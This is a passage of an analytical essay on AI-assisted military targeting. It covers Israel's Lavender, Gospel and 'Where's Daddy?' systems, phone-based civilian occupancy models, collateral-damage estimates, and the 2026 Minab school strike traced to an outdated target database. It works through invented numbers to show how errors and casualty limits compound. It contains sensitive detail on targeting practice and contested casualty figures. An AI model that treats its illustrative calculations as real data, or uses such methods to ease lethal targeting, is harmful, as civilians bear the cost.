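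Facial recognition software converts a face into a mathematical representation, compares it with stored ones, and scores how likely it is that two images show the same person. Somebody has to choose the lowest score that counts as a match. As with Lavender's ratings, a lower threshold produces more false matches and a higher one misses more people who are on the list.

Andersin distinguishes two uses. In verification, the software compares a person with one stored face, to check a claimed identity. In identification, it compares an unknown person with everyone in the database. The difference is large when the database is. Suppose that a single comparison wrongly produces a match once in 100,000 times. For verification, the chance of a false match is 0.001%. For a civilian whom the software compares with 37,000 stored faces, it is

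1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^37,000 ≈ 31%

if the comparisons are independent. These figures are invented, and real systems differ, but poor light, movement and awkward camera angles all make false matches more likely, and a drone's view of a damaged street may involve all of them. Andersin therefore concludes that face recognition can make identification more accurate, but that its value depends on the conditions.

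Andersin's main objection in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* is that such a system can establish who someone is but not his legal status, such as whether he is a civilian or is out of the fight. A match confirms that the man at the checkpoint is the man in the stored photograph. If the army put the photograph on the list because he once worked for the Internal Security Ministry, the wrong man is on the list, and better cameras would only identify him more reliably.

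A match score can also make the earlier stages seem more reliable than they are. An officer might see "99% match" beside a name from Lavender's list and become more confident that the man is a fighter, though the 99% concerns only whether his face matches. If the rating behind the name was right in 74% of cases, as in the invented example, the chance that the man is a member is only about 73%.

Andersin cites whistleblowers' claims that Israeli face recognition flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, and that soldiers wrongly arrested and interrogated them as a result. Those are serious harms, but an interrogator can discover the mistake and release the person. Schmitt notes that an army could use a database like Lavender to decide whom to detain or question. A list that is wrong about one person in four might be a defensible reason to question someone, but no one can correct the mistake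 after an air strike on that person's home.

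## The Gospel and estimates of civilian harm

An air strike on a suspect's home can kill everyone else inside, so it may be disproportionate even if the army is right about the suspect. In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly had software that suggested which buildings to bomb, alerted officers when a suspect had gone home, and estimated how many civilians were still living around him.

### Buildings on a list

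The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests structures as targets, whereas Lavender rated people. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reports that the Gospel cross-references phone conversations, satellite images and mobile-phone signals. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably learns the same way as Lavender, but outsiders know less about it.

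The Gospel's speed is better documented. +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, as saying that the army used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its AI-based targeting centre produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. By the army's count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. That is about 430 a day, compared with about 140 a day in 2021.

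The targets ranged from tunnels and weapons stores to the family homes of suspected militants. They also included "power targets", such as high-rises, universities and banks, which made up 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets. One intelligence source told +972 that officers looked for high-rises with half a floor that they could attribute to Hamas, sometimes a spokesperson's office. But a building's legal status depends on whether it contributes effectively to military action, and a press office normally does not. A program that always identified links to Hamas correctly could therefore still recommend civilian buildings.

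The army replied that it attacks military targets, not civilians, and that Hamas puts its fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and mosques. It also said it had made more than 25,000 live phone calls to warn people at or near targets. A senior intelligence official said the Gospel allowed strikes that did great damage to the enemy and "minimal damage to non-combatants".

### When the phone gets home

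According to the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, the program "Where's Daddy?" tracked thousands of people at once and alerted officers when a suspect got home. An officer could then mark the house for bombing. The officers agreed with the army that Hamas operates among civilians. But they said these strikes hit homes where there was no military activity, partly because a home was the easiest place for the surveillance system to find someone.

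An alert shows, at best, where a phone was at a certain time. One source described a target who was at home at 8 pm. By the time the air force bombed the house at 3 am, he had moved his family elsewhere, but two other families with children were in the building. Kingsley reports a similar delay in November 2023, when officers last checked on a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours before the strike. The strike killed two women, but he survived because he had left.

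If suspects leave home at an average rate of 5% an hour, the chance that a given suspect has gone after seven hours is about 30%. The delay reduces the expected military advantage accordingly, but not the danger to relatives who stay behind, and more people may have come in to sleep.

### How many deaths officers could accept

Before the war, Israeli officers often approved strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. Kingsley reports how the limits changed.

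| Date | Reported rule |
|---|---|
| Before the war | Often no civilians at risk; sometimes up to 5; rarely 10 or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 per strike, on the authority of mid-ranking officers |
| 8 October | Up to 500 a day across all strikes in Gaza; dropped two days later |
| 5 November | Special permission to endanger more than 10 in attacks on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat |
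| Late January 2024 | Special permission for nearly all strikes above 10, except against the most senior commanders |

One +972 source put the initial limit on civilian deaths for a junior suspect at 20, and another put it at 15. The officer B. said the limit fell to five after a week, which made attacks very difficult when the whole family was at home, and then rose again. The limits were far higher for senior commanders. One source said the army authorised killing about 300 civilians in an attack on Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander.

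The army told +972 that it assesses the military advantage and expected harm of each attack individually and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. It acknowledged to the *New York Times* that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its methods had consistently complied with the law.

A fixed limit on civilian deaths cannot by itself establish proportionality, because it leaves out the military advantage those deaths must be weighed against. Twenty deaths might be excessive in a strike on a junior fighter but not in a strike on a commander about to order a massacre. The US military had similar limits, called non-combatant casualty cut-off values. A general who helped run the war against Islamic State told a defence magazine that the limit was typically zero for a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. These limits determined when an officer had to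 ask a superior for approval, and a strike below the limit could still be unlawful.

Reports also describe the Israeli limit sometimes as the number of civilians a strike could kill and sometimes as the number it could endanger. If ten civilians are in a house and the blast would probably kill six, the strike is within a limit of eight if the limit counts deaths, but over it if the limit counts everyone endangered. An aid that displays "civilians: 6" should therefore at least label the figure as expected deaths or people endangered.

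### Building an estimate

A collateral damage estimate combines what the weapon does, how the buildings respond and how many people are in them. In its simplest form, the calculation is

expected deaths = sum over buildings of (civilians inside × share of them the strike would kill)

As an invented example, suppose an estimate assumes that eight civilians are in the target's house, where the bomb would kill 80% of them, and ten are next door, where it would kill 10%. The estimated death toll is 8 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.1, or 7.4. If 24 civilians are actually in the target's house, the figure should be 20.2. The occupancy error makes a strike that is just over a limit of 20 appear well under it, even though the bomb's effects were estimated correctly.

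The weapon's effects depend on its size and where it lands. The +972 sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, to save expensive bombs. An unguided bomb may miss the house the analyst studied and hit one that nobody studied. Explosives on the ground can add to the blast. After an Israeli strike on a hospital compound in October 2024, several displaced people burned to death, and Israeli officials said the missile had probably set off munitions that Hamas stored there. An estimate that covers only the missile would leave out such explosions.

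The harm a strike does to people in a building depends on the building's height, its materials and which floor they are on. A precision-guided one-ton bomb flattened the three-storey building where the Islamic Jihad commander Shaldan al-Najjar was visiting relatives. Although guidance could put the bomb on the right building, it could not confine the damage to one flat.

Even if all these inputs were correct, a count of expected deaths would leave out injuries to civilians and damage to civilian objects, which the proportionality rule also covers. For example, the count would be zero for a strike that killed nobody but destroyed a neighbourhood's only water pump.

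### Counting people by their phones

Occupancy was the weakest input to estimates of civilian harm in Gaza. In the most careful assessments, officers hacked a target's phone to hear who was with him, or tried to trace the phones of everyone who had lived in the building, which could take more than an hour. They often didn't have time to do this for junior suspects. Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley that officers routinely used a much simpler model.

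The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. Officers then assumed that people had left a given building at the same rate as the sector around it:

people in the building = residents before the war × estimated share remaining in the sector

If half of the sector's residents seemed to have left, a house for ten people counted as holding five. A source told +972 Magazine that the process was "completely automatic and statistical" and sometimes gave fractions of a person. The sources said the army did not watch the houses to check the estimates. Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha said the system that tracked the evacuation was not "100 percent perfect" but gave officers the information they needed to make a decision.

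Some evidence supports these accounts. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data on the 620 blocks in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website, apparently posted by mistake. The population figures matched ten-year-old census data. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for. It sent the military detailed questions that month and had received no reply by September.

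The model confuses people who have left with people whose phones have stopped working. If the number of phones per person stays the same, then

phone use now / phone use before = share of people remaining × share of their phones still working

Suppose half of the residents are still there but only 40% of their phones work. Phone use is then at 20% of its old level, and the model estimates that two people are in a house that had ten residents, when the expected number is five. To correct for dead phones, an army would need another source that showed how many there were. In December 2023, the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *Communications & Information Dynamics in Gaza* reported that the lack of electricity had left mobile phones inoperable.

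During a total telecom outage, phone data cannot show whether a house is occupied, because phones in occupied houses are disconnected too. Gaza had three such outages by 5 November 2023, according to AP's *Gaza's telecom services go down for 3rd time* (2023).

There was another outage on 16 November, when Israel struck a street in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City. The army said it was aiming at a tunnel. The strike hit the three-storey house of the Malaka family, where 16 people had lived before the war. Two surviving brothers told the *New York Times* that dozens of relatives had moved in, bringing the number inside to 52, and that at least 42 died.

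Most of the neighbourhood had left by then. If the model had put the share remaining at 20%, it would have estimated 3.2 people in the house, about a sixteenth of the true number. It is not known what estimate, if any, the officers used that day. Correcting for dead phones could not have made the estimate accurate, because the model multiplies the number of pre-war residents by the share remaining. Even a share of 100% gives only 16, so the model cannot represent a house that holds more people than it did before the war.

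Starting in November, US special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing badly wrong assessments. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones more to look for civilians, but little changed for at least several weeks. The military did not address questions about the model in its statement to the *New York Times*.

### Two strikes that each kill four on average

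Even if the model's total for a sector is correct, its figure for every house can be wrong, because people may be unevenly spread. Suppose ten houses held ten people each before the war, and half the residents have left. The model puts five people in every house. If the remaining fifty are sheltering in two of the houses, 25 in each, the other eight are empty.

A commander who sees only an average cannot tell these situations apart. Consider two proposed strikes:

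| | Strike A | Strike B |
|---|---|---|
| Who is there | Four civilians, for certain | A 90% chance of nobody, a 10% chance of forty civilians |
| Expected deaths, if the strike kills everyone there | 4 | 0.1 × 40 = 4 |
| Most likely number of deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Chance of more than 20 deaths | 0% | 10% |
| What a further look would probably find | The same four people | An empty building, or a reason to stop |

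Both strikes fall under a limit of 20 civilian deaths if officers compare the limit with the average, even though Strike B, which averages four deaths, will kill either no one or forty people. Reporting the most likely number instead would be worse, because that number is zero for Strike B and would make the strike look harmless.

The two strikes also call for different precautions. More surveillance of A would probably confirm what the commander already knows, so sparing the four people would require a smaller weapon, a warning, or an attack when the target is somewhere else. In B, surveillance is the obvious precaution. If a drone had a 90% chance of detecting the forty people when they were present, and the commander held fire whenever it did, expected deaths would fall from 4 to 0.4. The strike would still go ahead in about nine cases out of ten. An aid that showed "4" for both strikes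 would not show that an hour's delay might save far more lives in B than in A.

An aid that shows only the average would suit Schmitt and Schauss, who discount possible deaths by their probability, but not the Tallinn majority, who would count all forty people or none.

### Why the errors do not cancel

A crude model's mistakes partly even out over a long campaign if they are independent. If a force carried out 100 strikes like B and each house were crowded or empty independently of the others, about ten would be crowded and about 400 people would die. In 95% of such campaigns, the death toll would be between 200 and 640.

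In Gaza, many of the possible causes of error affected whole groups of houses at once. A power cut disconnects phones across a whole district, and an evacuation order sends families into the same remaining houses. Suppose the 100 houses are all crowded or all empty, depending on whether displaced people have moved into the district. The expected number of deaths is still 400, but there is now a 10% chance of 4,000.

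A constant bias is worse still. The average error over *n* strikes is

average error = *b* + (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

where *b* is the error common to all the estimates and each *e* is particular to one strike. As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and *b* stays the same. If the model misses three deaths per strike because it ignores displaced relatives, 1,000 strikes will kill about 3,000 more people than the estimates predicted.

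A limit on deaths can also turn errors that average out into a bias among approved strikes. Suppose every house in a district contains eight civilians, and the model estimates four for half of the houses and twelve for the rest. The estimates are right on average, but with a limit of five, officers approve strikes only on the houses with an estimate of four, so every strike they carry out endangers twice as many civilians as estimated.

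An army could discover such biases by counting the dead after each strike and comparing the count with the estimate. Eleven officers told Kingsley that the Israeli military rarely tried to, even in its reviews after attacks. The +972 sources said that, to save time, the military skipped its usual post-strike checks when the target was a junior suspect, and often did not know whether he had died. Without those counts, officers could not learn how far to trust the next estimate.

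### When the target may be a civilian

All these calculations leave the man the army wants to kill out of the civilian count, but his status may be in doubt too. Suppose he is 74% likely to be a fighter, like a man flagged in the earlier invented screening example, and four relatives are certain to be with him. Additional Protocol I does not specify how to count him, and different readings of the law give different answers.

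On the strictest reading of the presumption of civilian status, any real doubt about a person's status makes him a civilian, so attacking him is unlawful and the question of proportionality does not arise. Schmitt and Schauss would first ask whether the evidence about him is good enough for an attack. If it is, they treat him as the target and count only bystanders as civilian harm. The wording of the proportionality rule supports them, since it concerns "incidental" harm and the death of the person under attack is not incidental. His doubtful status still affects their assessment, because they discount the military advantage according to the probability that he is the right target.

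A third approach is to add the probability that the man is a civilian to the count. He has a 26% chance of being a civilian, so the expected number of civilian deaths is 4.26. This is the correct average, and without the added 0.26, the estimates for 1,000 such strikes would omit the deaths of 260 civilian men. But it would be dangerous to use this figure as the only legal test. Military advantage can easily outweigh 0.26 of a civilian death, so an officer could use the figure to justify attacking someone whom the presumption protects.

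It is better to settle the target's status first, whatever his value, and then show the commander both possible outcomes. There is a 74% chance that the strike kills a fighter and four civilians, and a 26% chance that it kills five civilians for no military advantage. Over 1,000 such strikes, the second outcome would account for about 1,300 civilian deaths. About a quarter of the strikes would have no lawful target, which is easy to miss if the commander sees only that the average number of civilian deaths per strike is 4.26 instead of 4.

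The other adults in the house are an easier case. If nobody has established that the target's brother is a fighter, he is presumed to be a civilian, and the estimate should count him as one whole person.

### Dorsey's case against the numbers

Some critics would object even to more accurate calculations. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (Dorsey, 2025) argues that reliance on computed figures displaces the judgment that proportionality requires and may make civilian deaths seem normal. It traces this reliance to the Vietnam War, when the US military used a data system to score its progress in pacifying villages. Such systems encourage people to treat anything that can't be measured as unimportant.

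This could happen, for example, through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes a commander who receives a casualty estimate early in planning and then adjusts around it, even when new information points elsewhere. A limit on deaths can have the same effect, since an officer who is allowed to accept 20 deaths is likely to think of 12 as low. Michael Schmitt told the *New York Times* that mid-ranking officers might read the daily limit of 500 as a quota to fill.

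Dorsey's other main argument is that the duties of constant care and precaution apply before and during any assessment of proportionality, because commanders can know what harm remains to be weighed only after taking precautions. An assessment that starts with "four expected deaths, limit 20" skips the question of whether those deaths could be avoided.

The two Israeli attacks on al-Najjar show how much a warning can matter. In August 2014, the army telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on his house, and everybody got out. On 10 October 2023, it gave no warning, and the strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family, according to his brother. The expected number of deaths therefore depended partly on the army's choice of whether to warn. Because the 2014 warning also let al-Najjar escape, an army could argue that warning such a target is not feasible. But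 a commander should address that argument before looking at the estimate.

The accounts from Gaza support Dorsey's argument about limits, because officers described applying one limit to all junior suspects without weighing what killing each of them would achieve. The accounts give less support to the idea that software was the cause. Generals set the limit at 20, and if they had set it at zero, officers using the same tools would have had to reject most strikes on family homes. Removing the estimates but keeping the permissive orders would not have protected the families.

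### Finding civilians nobody had noticed

Dorsey accepts that decision aids can inform commanders. The best argument for estimates is that they can reveal people planners would otherwise miss. Palantir makes this argument for Target Workbench, an application used by the US Air Force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports a 2025 demonstration by the company's engineers. Palantir sells the software, so it has an interest in saying that it protects civilians, and the article gives no figures on whether the software has reduced deaths.

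The software requires operators to run a "collateral concern check", which searches for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites near a proposed target. Commanders choose the search distance, the data sources and how many checks to run. Optional AI tools look for signs of civilians in drone footage, social media posts or reports by aid workers, and the user confirms or rejects each finding. If an aid worker had written a report about displaced families in the Malaka house, and an analyst had found it in time, it would have been far more informative than the neighbourhood's phone use.

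A search that finds nobody is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a house is 50% likely to be occupied, and the software detects the occupants of such a house 60% of the time and never reports people who aren't there. After a search with no result, the chance that the house is occupied is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%

A display that read "no civilians detected" would be accurate, but a hurried officer could easily conclude that the house was empty. The aid would have to show which sources it had searched, how recent they were and how often they miss people.

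The same tool can also allow more strikes by assuring planners sooner that an attack won't harm civilians. David Deptula, a retired general who embraces such software, said that in 2015 some targets in Syria took more than 45 days to approve because planners had to be certain of causing no civilian harm. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record on civilian harm, but sees a tension between its speed and the need to study carefully who is in the area. Whether civilians benefit depends on whether officers use the time they save to examine targets more carefully or to attack more of them.

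Every collateral concern check includes the No Strike List, a global register of protected civilian sites. The list can be out of date, which is one reason Palantir suggests adding newer sources. If a school is missing from the list, a second check against the same list will miss it too.

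## The Minab school strike: a status that had gone out of date

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, during morning lessons. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. US target data still listed it as military, although it had been a school for about ten years.

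The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but officials have told reporters enough to trace most of the steps from the wrong label in the database to the missile strike. Nobody seems to have misrecognised the object, since the data described a building and there was one there.

### The morning of the strike

Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites US officials who put the first air strikes across Iran at 9:45 am local time. The provincial governor said the school was struck an hour later. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, and describes three hits. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the children to an interior prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room.

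Other accounts report fewer missiles. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Satellite images described in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* show at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound next door and another that appears to have hit the school directly.

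A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission ruled out both a stray missile and incidental damage from an attack on the base. More accurate missile guidance would therefore not have prevented the children's deaths.

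AP also noted that there has been no final casualty count. The published figures differ partly because they count different people. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* relied on Iranian state media, as AP did. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) gives a toll when discussing the UN mission's report.

| Source | Children killed | Everyone killed |
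|---|---|---|
| CNN, from Iranian state media | At least 168 | At least 182, including 14 teachers |
| AP, from Iranian state media | Most of the total | 168 |
| Just Security | Most of the total | At least 165 |
| Opinio Juris, on the UN report | No separate figure | At least 156 |
| Erfan, from Bloomberg | At least 123 | More than 150 |

One outlet gives 168 as the number of children killed and another gives it as the total death toll, so one of them has probably mislabelled the figure. Defense One (2026) gave a total of 175. All these accounts are consistent with more than 150 deaths, most of them children.

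President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no known Tomahawks. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The administration has still not directly accepted responsibility, according to AP.

### How the old label survived

The change of use was easy to see from above. Just Security, drawing on reporting by the New York Times, dates it to between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The asphalt gained markings for a sports field, and the walls got a coat of blue and pink paint. The school had also had an online presence for years, and Newswav reports that a play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

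The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that an American analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The building came up for review several times, but nobody updated its entry.

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its planned automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Commanders had already faced the problem in Syria in the mid-2010s,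 when some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

CNN and the New York Times reported in March that officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates for the strike from the DIA's data. Just Security writes that the officers reportedly did not check the data against current images or intelligence.

The imagery used for the strike was seven years old, according to the New York Times as cited by The Decoder. It would therefore date from 2019, about three years after the conversion was complete. If the figure is right, even that image should have shown a fenced-off building with a sports field, and the military label was older than the picture. The case is usually described as a problem of old pictures, but a new photograph alone would not have corrected the label. Somebody still had to look at the photograph, ask what the building was for and change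 the entry.

An aid that displayed "imagery: 2019" beside "naval facility" would have made the label seem more recent than it was. The display would need to show the date when someone last assessed the building's use. A "last updated" date could also mislead, because a clerk who corrected a coordinate in 2025 would change that date without reassessing the building's use.

### Why a status needs a date

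A building normally remains a building until somebody demolishes it, but its use can change over a summer. Suppose that a share *q* of all military sites changes to civilian use each year, and that none of them changes back. The chance that a site is still military *t* years after the last check is

P(still military) = (1 − *q*)^*t*

This is the same kind of decay as in the example of the drone that loses its link, but over years instead of seconds. The table assumes that every entry was correct when somebody last checked it, and it uses an invented value of 2% for *q*.

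| Years since the last check | Still military | Wrong entries per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 20 |
| 5 | 90% | 96 |
| 10 | 82% | 183 |
| 13 | 77% | 231 |
| 20 | 67% | 332 |

After ten years without a check, about 180 of 1,000 entries are wrong, although nobody has made a new mistake. The 13-year row would apply to a label last checked in 2013, when the changes at Minab may have begun.

Most of the wrong entries would not be schools, and many would be empty sheds or private warehouses. But if only one in ten of the 183 had become a school, a clinic or a block of flats, a list of 1,000 would include 18 such places. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. These error counts are not estimates for Iran, where analysts had presumably checked many of the entries and where the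 rate of change surely differs between a radar station and a building on the edge of a base.

The arithmetic also applies to confidence scores. If an analyst was 99% sure in 2013 that a building was military, and nobody has checked since, the figure for 2026 should be 0.99 × 0.98^13, or about 76%. A screen that still showed 99% would be wrong for a decision made in 2026, even if the score was perfectly calibrated when the analyst entered it.

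Confidence that a site is still military falls slowly as the assessment ages, but a new look at the site can change it at once. After ten years, the odds that a site is still military are about 4.5 to 1. Suppose a new image shows a playground, painted walls and a fence between the building and the base, a combination 50 times as likely at a civilian site as at a military one. The odds fall to about 0.09 to 1, or a probability of 8%. The main use of a date is therefore to show analysts which sites to check again, because checking tells them more than subtracting two percentage points a year.

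### The checks before the strike

The target could have been checked again at several points. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that human reviewers would have gone over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed anything odd, they would commonly have sent the target for analysis by computer vision, which can compare satellite images for changes. The experts who spoke to Semafor did not know whether anyone had requested this analysis.

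Under the practice Semafor describes, the software would search for changes only after a person had already spotted something wrong. That wastes the software, because a program can compare two images of the same place and repeat this across thousands of sites, whereas a tired reviewer can easily miss a change he is not looking for.

US doctrine also includes an optional process called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether anyone started vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He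 said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence, and three sources said that officials ignored repeated warnings to verify it again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In a later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen describes senior commanders bypassing the warnings and approving strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the school strike.

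These warnings reached commanders, unlike the 2019 note, which contained the specific fact that mattered but never reached anyone who could act on it. As far as is known, though, the warnings concerned only the age of the intelligence, and nothing in them would have singled out a school.

### A warning on nearly every target

It is not publicly known whether commanders dismissed the warnings one at a time or all together. A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose a list has 900 entries that are ten years old and 100 that are one year old, and the platform attaches a warning to any entry older than two years. If each entry has a 2% chance of going out of date each year, about 165 of the old entries and two of the recent ones are wrong.

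An officer who sees the warning should conclude that the entry has an 18% chance of being wrong, but the average for the whole list is 17%. Although the warning is accurate, it barely helps him decide which targets to worry about. To act on every warning, he would have to recheck 900 targets before the war starts. If he can dismiss each one with a click, he is likely to dismiss them all, probably without reading them.

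Suppose software compares old and new images of the 900 sites. It flags 80% of the sites that have changed use and mistakenly flags 5% of those that have not.

| What officers do | Entries to recheck | Wrong entries found | Wrong entries left on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck everything with an age warning | 900 | 165 | 2 |
| Dismiss all the warnings | 0 | 0 | 167 |
| Recheck only sites with signs of change | 169 | 132 | 35 |

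The last row assumes that a recheck always gets the right answer. Even then, rechecking only the flagged entries leaves 35 errors, so it doesn't replace checking everything when there is time. But more than three quarters of the flagged entries are wrong, and the number of checks falls from 900 to 169, which a commander would find much harder to call infeasible.

The platform could also make warnings about old entries harder to dismiss. For example, it could keep an old entry off the strike list until a named officer had recorded what he looked at for that target and when. This would take time, and an officer in a hurry could still type "checked" for 900 targets without checking them, but investigators would at least have a record of who dismissed each warning.

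### Did people or software make the mistake?

Semafor's sources said in March that humans, not AI, were to blame. They thought the compound had probably been on a target list that the United States has compiled over decades. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *lessons learned from the minab school strike*, the internal report denied that the technology had caused the misidentification and described a human error of a kind common in war. Defense One objected to loose accounts of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which is one component of the much larger Maven Smart System.

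Bloomberg's September investigation reported a bigger role for AI. According to Erfan's summary, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. The newsletter's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, goes well beyond that finding.

The staffing cuts are easier to document. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

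The March and September accounts are easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest. The military label dated from the building's years as part of the base, which ended by 2016. Project Maven began in 2017, so it cannot have created the label. But people can rely too heavily on software that did not make the original error. An officer who sees a target on Maven's map with coordinates, a suggested weapon and a time to strike may assume that somebody has already established what it is. Just Security suggests that AI may have "laundered" the old classification into the strike plan and given it "a false aura of analytical confidence".

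Nobody outside the military can yet say whether this happened. Finding out would require records showing what Maven displayed for this building, whether the display included the label's age, and whether anyone skipped a check because the software seemed to have done it.

The former officials who spoke to O'Connor in November said that AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A program built for that purpose could work flawlessly and still pass on every error in the database faster than before. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar warning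 from critics at a Washington hearing in September.

### Verification and fault

Just Security separates whether the strike broke the law of armed conflict from whether anyone committed a crime. An attack aimed at a school is on its face a violation, regardless of how a database classifies the building. But the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful, so most of the argument is about what it was reasonable to believe.

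The presumption of civilian status gave the school less protection than one might expect, because an officer who read "naval facility" had no particular reason to doubt the label. The age warnings should have created that doubt. The revised US manual calls for evidence that a building is a military objective now. An entry that nobody has confirmed for a decade is weak evidence of that, though it is good evidence of what the building used to be.

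Just Security finds the clearest failure in the duty to verify, and it treats this as a separate violation from the attack on the school itself. The building was fixed, the Americans could obtain images of it, and its conversion was visible even in unclassified images. In those circumstances, using data that was years out of date is hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible". Checking would also have taken little time. If an analyst could compare an entry with a recent image and a public map in ten minutes, 1,000 entries would take 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for 20 analysts. The attackers had chosen the day the war began, so they did not face the time pressure of a patrol about to come under fire.

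Völkerrechtsblog argues that if an aid is part of the targeting process, the duty to verify extends to precautions that ensure the aid itself is accurate and reliable. For Minab, that would mean checking the entry and also testing whether Maven showed users how old entries were.

Later safeguards could not make up for the wrong label, because they depended on it. Just Security points out that a military lawyer who relied on the DIA's classification would not have discovered the mistake. An officer assessing proportionality might have expected few civilian deaths because he believed the building was military and unoccupied. Even a careful collateral damage estimate could therefore have left out all the children in the school.

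With the second and third missiles, the attackers may also have breached their duty of constant care if officers knew what the first had hit, or if nobody reassessed the target because the missiles were already programmed.

Just Security argued in March that the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime, and that even gross negligence is not enough. A strike based on an outdated entry that nobody in the chain knew was wrong would fall well short of that standard. The United States is also not a party to the treaty. Just Security considered a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that they intended to hit a school.

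According to the Just Security analysis, which came out before CNN reported the bypassed warnings, command responsibility was unlikely without evidence that commanders were specifically warned of the misclassification. A general warning about old data does not meet that standard, but it makes ignorance harder to excuse and strengthens the case for dereliction.

In September, the UN mission went further and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the United States had acted recklessly. The US government had not answered the mission's questions, and the mission had not received the full results of the American investigation. The White House and the State Department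 rejected its findings.

Independent lawyers also had doubts about the war-crimes analysis. Opinio Juris calls it unconvincing, although its writer has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran have all committed war crimes during the conflict. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

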